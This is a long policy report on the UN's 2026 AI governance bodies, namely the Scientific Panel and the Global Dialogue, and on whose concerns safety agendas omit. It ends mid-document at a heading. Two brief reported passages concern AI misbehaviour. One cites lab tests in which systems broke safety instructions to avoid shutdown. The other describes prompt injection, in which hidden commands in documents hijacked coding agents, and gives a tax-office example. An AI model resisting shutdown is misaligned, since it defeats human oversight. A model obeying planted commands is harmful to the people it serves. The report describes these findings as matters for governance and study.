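More than 2,600 people became candidates after the Secretary-General's open call for members, according to ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026), and about one in 65 was selected. Under the resolution, he had to look for expertise in AI and related fields and for a balance of regions and sexes. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the June draft had only encouraged.

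Less is documented about who did the sifting. Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, a machine-generated summary of a press briefing, names the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office as reviewers. All three also serve in the Dialogue's secretariat.

The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on them as a single list. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he had links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine could not reject him alone, so it abstained on the whole list.

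The United States requested the recorded vote, held in February 2026. The vote was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia abstained, and 72 members cast no vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. In her view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

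The United States had not always resisted so openly. In August 2025 it let the resolution pass without a vote, although that same morning it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It came out against the Dialogue a month later, the day before the launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Eight days after the Panel's term began, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). American allies in Europe and Asia nevertheless voted for the Panel, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

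Several governments that supported the Panel told it at the meeting what to work on. China's delegate wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". Britain's asked members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. The European Union stressed scientific independence. None of these requests binds the Panel. Its members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, met in Madrid in April and published their preliminary report on 1 July, which they had less than five months to write.

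### What 1,500 submissions asked for

Under the resolution, the Dialogue's two co-chairs choose its main topics and write the summary afterwards. The President of the General Assembly appoints them, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs for 2026 were the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They held consultations from January and took written submissions until the end of April.

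More than 1,500 submissions arrived. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

The split does not show that governments don't care about safety. People chose whether to write in, so the results describe only those who took part, not the public or even all governments. The ITU's statement gives neither the number of submissions from each group nor the size of the gaps. Most UN members are developing countries, so governments as a group could rank capacity-building first even if every rich one preferred safety. A ministry in a country with few computing resources may also see capacity-building as a condition of safety, because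 without trained staff it cannot test a system or follow a warning about one.

The co-chairs then had to fit seven themes into a meeting that the resolution limits to two days. They grouped the themes into four sessions, which the United Nations published in advance, and combined safety with interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together without being identical. In the draft that IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, described during the consultations, the safety session was subtitled "Responsible and interoperable approaches". By the time of the meeting, the subtitle was "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which dropped "responsible" and was closer to the wording that governments had agreed in the resolution. Using agreed wording was probably safer for the co-chairs, who needed to keep all member states involved.

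### The safety session

The session took place on the second morning and lasted just under three hours. A facilitator from WIPO opened it by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs. Countries use different sockets and voltages, but travellers' laptops still work because engineers have made adapters. The facilitator argued that harmonising AI laws is similarly "neither realistic nor entirely necessary", but that making them work together is essential. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, also said the aim was to connect different approaches without merging them into one model.

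This framing offers something to developing countries, which have often had to adopt rules that others wrote. It also solves a real problem, which Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys illustrated, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. An international technical standard and the EU's AI law both require transparency, but the standard requires a company to be able to explain its model, while the law requires it to keep evidence such as system logs. Infosys tried to use AI to match the two sets of rules and found that it had to go through the requirements one by one. Japan's representative was more hopeful, saying his government had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with the Southeast Asian one and found far more in common than in conflict.

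But this framing leads delegates to ask how one country's tests can satisfy another's regulator, which gives them no particular reason to discuss whether some models are too dangerous to release. The session's two leaders tried to widen the discussion. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks people measure and in which languages. She proposed that governments agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk, compatible accident reporting and multilingual tests before the 2027 Dialogue. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted independent testing and early precautions against the most severe risks.

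Two months later, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026) argued more bluntly in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Finlay could say this more easily in a newspaper article than on behalf of a session of governments.

At the end of the morning, a facilitator asked audience members to write one of their own priorities on a sticky note and hand it in at the door for the co-chairs to consider. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, helped organise an event in Geneva where participants doubted that such contributions had much effect. They agreed that UN processes on AI had created places to exchange views but had not made clear how outsiders' input shaped the results.

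### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Speakers at the closing ceremony had given higher figures of 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, but those were for registrations.

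The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" that the co-chairs saw:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide effects on society, so governments should weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
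- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, offers a distinctive place to cooperate on approaches that work together.

Risk from the most capable models is not one of the four items on the list. Three of the Geneva sessions have a clear counterpart there. The last item includes the safety session's idea of compatible rules, but not safety itself. Most non-governmental groups had put safety first. Guterres also listed it first among four priorities at the opening, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

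The co-chairs may have left out advanced models simply because they were listing points of agreement, and governments did not agree about those models. According to the summary, views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". But lack of agreement cannot explain the whole list, which includes human rights even though several delegations did not mention them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, compared what delegations said in Geneva. The statement of the Group of 77 and China contained no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan's and Türkiye's did not mention human rights either.

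The co-chairs could also have drawn a fifth item from Tammsaar's closing speech, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He told delegates that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify and govern them, and he mentioned a shared minimum baseline for safety. The co-chairs therefore had real power as drafters, as did the WIPO chair who sorted the 111 development proposals. They may have had good reasons for the omission, such as keeping reluctant governments in the process, but anyone who reads only the four points will miss what many participants cared about most.

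A high place on the list does not guarantee money for capacity-building. Under the resolution, the secretariat works within existing resources, and developing countries' travel depends on voluntary donations. Guterres has proposed a $3 billion global AI fund. At Geneva, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI projects across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the projects involved more than one body, and they included far more software tools and research papers than training.

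### What governments will settle by September 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the new co-chairs as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, whom the President of the General Assembly appointed on 16 October 2026. South Korea belongs to the Network and co-hosted the Seoul summit, so one co-chair represents a government that has already worked on the risks of advanced models.

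The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors. They must bring governments to "common understandings" on priority areas, which will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. They also have less time, with 199 days between their appointment and the meeting, whereas Tammsaar said the first team had worked for 249. Joris de Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recommends using the Panel's work to guide the choice of themes. That would give model risk a better chance of being included, because the Panel's report covers safety and security as well as capacity. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora similarly want a formal channel for the Panel's evidence. The Panel currently presents its report to the Dialogue, but governments have no duty to respond.

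The future of both bodies also depends on the review, after which the General Assembly may consider whether to continue their terms of reference. Panel members hold their seats until February 2029, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. Every government with a view on the UN's role in AI therefore has an interest in the review's scope.

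The scope of the Global Digital Compact review is still undecided. Officials appointed by the President of the General Assembly will lead the review. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) describes a narrow review, which would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, and a wide one, which would assess every other arrangement for governing AI against a single set of expectations. Those arrangements include the Network, the G7's code and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. A wide review would let countries outside those groups comment on rules that affect them. Schoemaker works for the UN's own university and has reason to favour a large role for the UN, but the choice he describes is real. Because negotiators dropped the promised chapter on AI, resolution 79/325 does not guarantee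 how much of the review will concern AI.

Guterres has meanwhile asked for much more. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can start a debate, but he cannot get an item through the review by himself. His successor takes office on 1 January 2027, so someone else will have to pursue the deadline, which falls two months after the review.

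### Universal membership and weak agreements

In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), De Mooij argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. He says its great difficulty is getting beyond the lowest common denominator.

The evidence so far supports him in part. Bargaining softened the declaration into understandings, and few governments would object to any of the four areas of convergence, which leave out Austria's call for a binding framework. Large blocs can also soften their own members' positions. Uruguay's national statement in Geneva referred to AI grounded in international human rights law, but the statement it delivered for the Group of 77 and China did not.

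Yet the small clubs and invitation-only summits have produced cautious texts too. The New Delhi declaration left safety to voluntary measures by industry, even though it didn't need the agreement of 193 states. The UN's agenda also includes subjects that the Network's lacks, and some of them could lead to commitments. Ayalew et al. found that the only recurring theme in delegations' statements was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. Governments that are equally worried about the most advanced models may still get further in smaller forums.

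Much depends on whether governments insist on consensus. The General Assembly can vote, and it appointed the Panel over American objections by 117 to 2. If developing countries wanted it, a similar majority could adopt a stronger text on AI in September 2027, including one on testing advanced models. But the Assembly's resolutions generally do not bind states or companies, so the United States and its companies could ignore a text adopted over American objections. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures Bogantes Zamora cited in Geneva.

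## Whose concerns about AI are left off?

In September 2026, 194 delegations spoke in the UN General Assembly's yearly general debate, and 128 of them raised AI. Four years earlier, only five had. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations had addressed AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). These speeches are a public record of what governments want others to discuss.

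Six concerns recur in such speeches and in research on AI in poorer countries:

- AI systems fail in languages that nobody tested.
- Software wrongly shuts people out of credit, identity schemes or welfare.
- The workers who prepare training data earn little and see disturbing material.
- AI uses minerals, energy and water, often at the expense of people who gain little from it.
- Countries depend on foreign models that they cannot inspect or change.
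- Many people have no access to AI at all.

### Model risk and deployment risk

Several of these concerns are what Liz Orembo calls deployment risks in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). These risks appear after a system leaves the laboratory, and she includes discrimination, surveillance, language failures and decisions that nobody can challenge. Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks, such as deception or help with a biological attack, deserve serious attention. She objects that most international safety work measures only model risks.

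Her main point is that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm when it is used elsewhere, because the institutions around it are different there. Suppose lenders in London and Nairobi use the same model to screen applicants. An applicant in London usually has payslips and a credit history, and can take a wrongful refusal to an ombudsman. A market trader in Nairobi who is paid in cash may have no such records, so the model rates her as a bad risk, and she may never learn why. A test of whether the model helps people build weapons would not detect this problem in either city.

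Orembo thinks that safety rules take for granted things like working courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that exposes failures. A company's transparency report changes little where journalists can't investigate it and regulators can't act on it.

Orembo's article contains examples but no measurements. However, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) takes a similar view of testing, arguing that evaluators should examine the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone. Rich countries have deployment risks too. The Panel cites at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States linked to police use of facial recognition, and nearly all the people arrested were Black.

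The distinction between harms that show up in testing and harms that arise in deployment has limits. A model that refuses in English to explain how to commit fraud but complies in Telugu has a defect that testers can find in the laboratory, although it matters most where people speak Telugu. The harms of data work and mining fit neither category because they happen before there is a finished model to test or deploy. Lack of access to AI is a missing benefit rather than a danger, so a safety body has an obvious reason to leave it to others.

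In the table below, a body leaves a concern off if it has no theme, section or test devoted to it.

| Concern | Left off by | Covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested languages | The Network's guide of July 2026 | The Network's joint tests, for about ten languages; the Panel; the New Delhi company commitments |
| Credit, identity and welfare | The Network; the International AI Safety Report | The Dialogue, under human rights and oversight; the Council of Europe convention |
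| Data work | The Network; the International AI Safety Report; the New Delhi themes | The Panel, as a subject that needs research |
| Minerals, energy and water | The Network; the 2026 International AI Safety Report | The Panel; the African Union's AI strategy; New Delhi, for energy |
| Dependence on foreign models | The Network; the 2026 International AI Safety Report | The Panel; the Dialogue, under open models |
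| Lack of access to AI | The Network; the 2026 International AI Safety Report | The Dialogue; New Delhi; the Panel |

### Languages that nobody tested

Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The Panel reports that machine translation of the language has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It also changed a sentence about intravenous antibiotics to tell the patient they had received intravenous insecticides. These cases come from a 2025 study of medical translation by Nigatu and colleagues, and they show that dangerous errors happen but not how often.

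In *All Languages Matter* (2024), which the Panel also cites, Wang and colleagues measured a related gap. They tested four language models, including ChatGPT, on prompts covering 14 kinds of safety issue in ten widely used languages. All four models gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. ChatGPT answered 19.1% of the non-English prompts unsafely, and the researchers cut this to 9.7% just by changing the instructions that accompanied each prompt.

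Companies have since replaced those models, and the Network's 2025 joint test found a smaller difference between English and other languages. But both studies used languages with tens of millions of speakers, so they are weak evidence about Tigrinya, where failures may be worse. The Panel thinks the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. It estimates that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages already have the data and digital foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI, far more than any official test has covered.

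In September 2025 a researcher told even the UN Security Council that leading AI models underperform in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, according to the UN record of the meeting. The concern is therefore well known, but no institution regularly tests models in the smaller languages, and the Network's members chose languages that their own staff could speak.

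### Credit, identity and welfare

The Indian state of Telangana used software called Samagra Vedika to combine government records and check who qualified for subsidised food. Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reported that the system had confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and that the state denied the rickshaw puller's family the subsidy.

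Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. By July of that year officials had processed about 206,000 of the recheck applications and found about 15,500 of the applicants (7.5%) eligible. The error rate for all the cancellations could be lower, because people who felt wronged were the most likely to apply, or higher, because some families probably gave up or never heard of the recheck. Officials may also have cancelled some of the cards for reasons unrelated to the software.

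Such a case is outside the scope of both the Network and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues limit to general-purpose AI. The Dialogue's themes of human rights and human oversight would include it, but the Dialogue exists to exchange experience and has no power to investigate. Finding the errors in Telangana took a court order and checks on individual households.

### Workers, minerals, energy and water

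Data workers label text and images so that developers can train a model or filter its answers. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said its fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

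The labels helped OpenAI build a filter that kept such material from ChatGPT's users. This was safety work, and it exposed the workers to the content it protected others from. An agenda limited to what models do would cover the filter's success but not the workers. Kenya has belonged to the Network since 2024, but none of the Network's guidance or tests concerns data work. The Panel mentions data work only in a list of evidence gaps, as one link in a supply chain that needs further investigation. TIME's report covered one contract, and a systematic study of wages and working conditions across countries would make the subject much harder to ignore.

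Environmental harms have received more scientific attention. According to the Panel, AI's growing use of energy and water, its emissions, its demand for minerals and its electronic waste disproportionately affect the Global South. It adds that researchers have paid too little attention to the politics of mineral supply, and that nobody yet measures AI's environmental effects in a standard way from mining to disposal. The Panel may say more in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

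African governments put the matter on their own list earlier. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in July 2024 that names four types of risk, as Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies
- system-level risks, such as bias, discrimination and misuse of personal data
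- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

Okolo and Raji say the attention to the environment comes partly from Africa's history of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies. This fits the complaint of the Chilean residents who opposed a data centre during a drought. Their dispute had no obvious place at the Bletchley summit.

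Minerals are also a source of bargaining power. In her speech to the General Assembly, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to process more of its minerals itself. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes both speeches. A government that sells minerals may care more about its share of the income than about the people who live beside the mine, so an agenda item on minerals could serve either the government or those residents.

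### Foreign models, or none

The Panel reports that about a quarter of the world's people are offline. The share is far higher in low-income countries, where only 27% of people used the internet, according to 2024 figures cited by Okolo and Raji. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%.

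A government can gain access to AI while losing independence. If a health ministry buys a foreign chatbot service, its nurses get AI, but the company decides which languages to support and which safeguards to apply, and it can withdraw the service. The Panel warns that countries in this position may lose practical control over AI's "standards, safeguards and local fit". Open-weight models partly solve this problem because a ministry can run them on its own computers, keep patients' data in the country and adapt them to local needs, but anyone else can also remove their safeguards.

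Some evidence supports the case for local systems. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in one country's national health application assessed patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. But it does not say how many patients took part or who judged the answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. A locally adapted tool could also be built on a foreign model, which would leave the country with better accuracy but still dependent on foreign technology.

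The Panel notes that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and Britain nearly lost advance access to American ones in 2026. But Britain could complain directly to the US government and the companies, while most developing countries have no comparable channel.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

Developing countries wanted a greater say, but for different purposes. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the most careful position, at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. He said that Pakistan took calls to pace the most advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, existing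 divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion.

Dar took model risk seriously. He named human control at every stage of AI's design and development as the foremost priority, and he said that people must limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities. He also called for restraint in military AI, which the Security Council can discuss but the Dialogue cannot. He argued that the dangers of uncontrolled AI would fall on everybody, so a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage them. He wanted those decisions made in UN forums open to all, although Pakistan had also become a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed.

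Nigeria took a different line in a statement that its vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivered for President Bola Tinubu. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," it read. The government accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed the technology's potential benefits for health, farming, schools and productivity. Jahangir and Hendrix read the statement as resistance to putting risk first. Nigeria had signed the Seoul ministerial statement on safety two years earlier, so its government may object more to the balance of the discussion than to safety.

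Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that because AI will affect every state, it needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her argument is about procedure and would be compatible with strict or loose rules. South Africa's Lamola asked for something similar on behalf of Africa and combined it with his demand about minerals.

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and to decide how to use them for its own goals. That is hard to reconcile with Mottley's shared rules, because any common rule limits some country's choices. His position also reflects the fact that India has the engineers and the market to build its own models, whereas Barbados is unlikely to build any.

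Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected regulation in advance and promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, as well as tax incentives. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI and said it was long overdue. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned that the digital divide could become a divide in AI. An agenda item on binding rules would therefore immediately divide these governments, whereas one on access to technology would attract most of them. This helps explain why access was the one recurring theme in the Geneva statements, and why a broad agenda tends to converge on it.

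The quotations are excerpts from longer General Assembly speeches, which leaders use to address voters at home as well as other governments. The quotations are therefore better evidence of what each government wanted people to hear than of what it would insist on in a negotiation.

### What citizens fear

A government's priorities can differ from those of its citizens. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Respondents in every country ranked cybersecurity at or near the top of their worries about AI. In India and South Africa, losing jobs to automation was also a top concern. The passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote from those two countries' 2026 speeches do not mention jobs.

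The researchers collected the answers in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed since. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute over agendas. Cyber attacks, which ordinary people fear, are among the main subjects of the Network's tests, so a narrow agenda already covers them, while jobs are a typical item on a broad agenda.

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that across 25 countries a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern does not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy and Brazil, compared with 16% in South Korea.

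Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Japanese and Germans, though Kenya and India are among the countries with the most at stake. Surveys are therefore a poor guide to the risks of deploying AI. A family that loses its food card because two men have similar names may not know that a computer made the mistake, and will not tell a pollster that it fears AI.

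Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. Campaigners in Telangana, where the state itself was using the software, would question that confidence. Governments run many of the welfare and identity systems that worry Orembo, so they have little reason to raise the subject abroad. In the extracts Jahangir and Hendrix chose from 11 governments, nobody mentions wrongful exclusion from welfare or credit. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, mentioned social security, but as a service that AI could improve for everyone.

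Adding more governments to a body would therefore bring in only some of the missing concerns. Ministers can argue for access and computing power, but data workers and rejected claimants mostly rely on journalists, courts and civil society groups, which Orembo says often see the harm long before it appears in official reports. Civil society's priorities also differ from those of governments, though they are not simply the opposite. In the 1,500 submissions to the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

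### What development forums leave out

Loss of control is the clearest omission in the other direction. None of the African Union's four types of risk, as Okolo and Raji summarise them, concerns an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. Safety was one of seven themes at the New Delhi summit, and the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue did not list the most capable models among their areas of convergence.

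The evidence does not suggest that developing countries can safely leave the matter to others. The Panel says that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems in laboratory tests broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also finds that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, because it has less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. In one set of tests, attackers hid harmful commands in documents that popular coding agents read, and as many as 84% of the attacks succeeded.

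A tax office in a poor country might use an AI agent to process returns. If the agent obeyed instructions hidden in a taxpayer's file, the office may have no security team to notice. The office would need to know about the weakness in the model, which is a subject for the Network, and how the agent behaves in the office's language and software, which is a subject for deployment testing. A capacity-building programme that taught officials only how to use the agent would leave them exposed to both problems.

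Some developing countries' representatives have made this connection. Dar put human control first, and Research ICT Africa took part in a roundtable on catastrophic risks in New Delhi because it thought African policy debates had neglected them. Bengio warned the Security Council about AI that works independently of human control, a danger he said "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance.

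Safety bodies say that other organizations cover welfare and language, and development bodies can say the same about what they omit. This division works reasonably well for Britain or Japan, which belong to the Network and send large delegations to the other bodies. Ethiopia is outside the Network, which has never run a joint test in Tigrinya. The African Union's strategy covers Ethiopia but has no category for loss of control. Of the main international bodies, only the Panel has presented both problems to the Ethiopian government, and it is not allowed to recommend what to do about either.

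## Is a narrow safety agenda justified?

Every agenda leaves something out, so omissions alone don't show that an agenda is bad. Supporters of a narrow safety agenda want it limited to a short list of dangers from the most capable AI models, and most are content for a few well-equipped states to write the list. The Bletchley summit and the Network both took this approach. Some critics would add other harms, some would let more countries help write the list, and many want both.

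### The case for a short list

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the British research organisation GovAI. She gives three reasons why officials in rich countries prefer exclusive forums, though she disagrees with that preference. The first is that few countries build the most capable models, so agreement among them could remove much of the danger. The others are that small, similar groups agree sooner and that their rules often spread. For example, the OECD and the G20 first discussed a minimum tax on companies among themselves, and more than 130 countries later joined the plan.

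Some of the dangers are also harder to undo than the harms critics want to add. A court can restore a food card that a state cancelled by mistake, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or an AI system that has escaped human control. Countries that had no part in building the AI would suffer too, so they benefit when others control it. Chesterman thinks the real gap in international rules is the lack of red lines, especially for AI that people could not control or contain. He thinks governments can deal with bias and unsafe products under existing human rights and product liability law.

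*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* offers a way to test such claims. It starts from the premise that international cooperation is costly and that many AI problems do not need it. The case for cooperation is stronger when harm crosses borders, companies move to wherever rules are loosest, governments differ in their ability to regulate, or national rules must work together. AI help with a biological attack easily meets the first condition, but the wrongly cancelled food cards in Telangana do not, because the harm stayed inside one Indian state. Governments' unequal ability to regulate favours the critics, though, because it is a reason to put capacity-building on the international agenda.

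Speed also matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. By contrast, WIPO's members took 25 years to agree on one disclosure rule for patents. Amodei now wants binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Audits might suit a rich company better than its smaller rivals, but a reply published by the Toda Peace Institute treats the request as significant because a developer has a strong commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

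Velasco and colleagues add that a clear scope helps negotiators succeed, and partly credit it for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer. The AI summits give this argument some support. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* contrasts the broad programme in New Delhi with Bletchley's declaration on loss of control and the testing commitments that companies made in Seoul. A Deccan Herald article scathing about the whole series still says Bletchley came closest to concrete government commitments, while calling it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair". But four summits are too few to isolate the effect of a long agenda, and the change of American government between Seoul and Paris may matter just as much.

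Technical institutes have a practical reason to keep their agendas short. Even the more established ones have small teams, so every added subject leaves fewer people for the others. Velasco and colleagues also note that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that handle broader AI issues, and see no need for the summits to duplicate that work.

### The case against

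Calling an issue "safety" gives it priority, and someone has to decide which issues qualify. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) distinguishes misuse from "missed use". Rich countries worry mainly about weapons, disinformation and loss of control, while developing countries worry more about missing out on what AI could do for farming, health and schools. LaForge wants the risks that matter to developing countries to be given equal weight. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) keeps the focus on frontier AI but defines safety to include its ethical, economic and environmental harms as well as existential risk. Even the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which narrowed its own scope, has a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw that ties safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and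 data.

The choice of definition is political, but some definitions can still be better than others. Even a government with no AI laboratory has good reason to fear a system nobody can control. The critics argue that supporters of a narrow list have to persuade other governments that it deserves priority, and cannot present that priority as a technical finding.

The concentration of AI development supports the case for a small group, but it also worries LaForge. He cites a count in which 101 of the 109 most important models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and only two from the Global South. Of nearly 500 AI policies and standards written between 2011 and 2023, 7% came from Latin America and Africa. He concludes that the rules will follow the interests of the countries that make the technology.

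People who live with a harm often know things about it that testers do not. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners, mostly from the Global South, gives the example of the Kenyan mobile-money service M-PESA. It lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but exposed users to new kinds of fraud, so policymakers in the region had to work out responses early. Kenya later contributed fraud tasks to one of the Network's joint tests, so this kind of knowledge can be used directly in technical work.

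A short list may also be hard to lengthen later. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, warn that infrastructure and rules become hard to reverse once countries have built around them, and that African states could come to depend on other people's governance as well as their technology. TRIPS is a fair example, since its 20-year minimum patent term still applies three decades on. But the same argument supports early action on the most capable models. Chesterman recalls the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, in which regulators who act early know little about the risks, and those who wait find change more expensive.

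Controls could also keep latecomers out, the fear behind Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix reported. LaForge thinks model licences and heavy reporting duties might suit Brussels or Beijing but would stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasilia. He offers no measurements, and supporters of frontier rules can reasonably answer that such rules would apply to a few giant companies, not to start-ups in Nairobi.

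That answer weakens over time. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models catch up with the hacking abilities of closed ones within months. A rule that applies above a fixed level of ability will therefore soon cover a small firm that adapts a free model, while a rule that applies only to the newest models will miss last year's dangerous ones. Exempting poor countries would not solve the problem either. Adan points out that one country's failure to stop the publication of AI tools useful for biological weapons could have consequences everywhere.

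The weakest part of the case for a narrow agenda is the promise that other bodies will handle the remaining harms. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, observes that technology executives attend the summits while ignoring other forums on AI governance. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's Advisory Body, says that when governments discussed new institutions in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money". His confidence in existing law also needs qualifying. The courts did act in Telangana, but India's Supreme Court ordered the recheck three years after the cancellations had ended.

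### How likely and how near are the gravest dangers?

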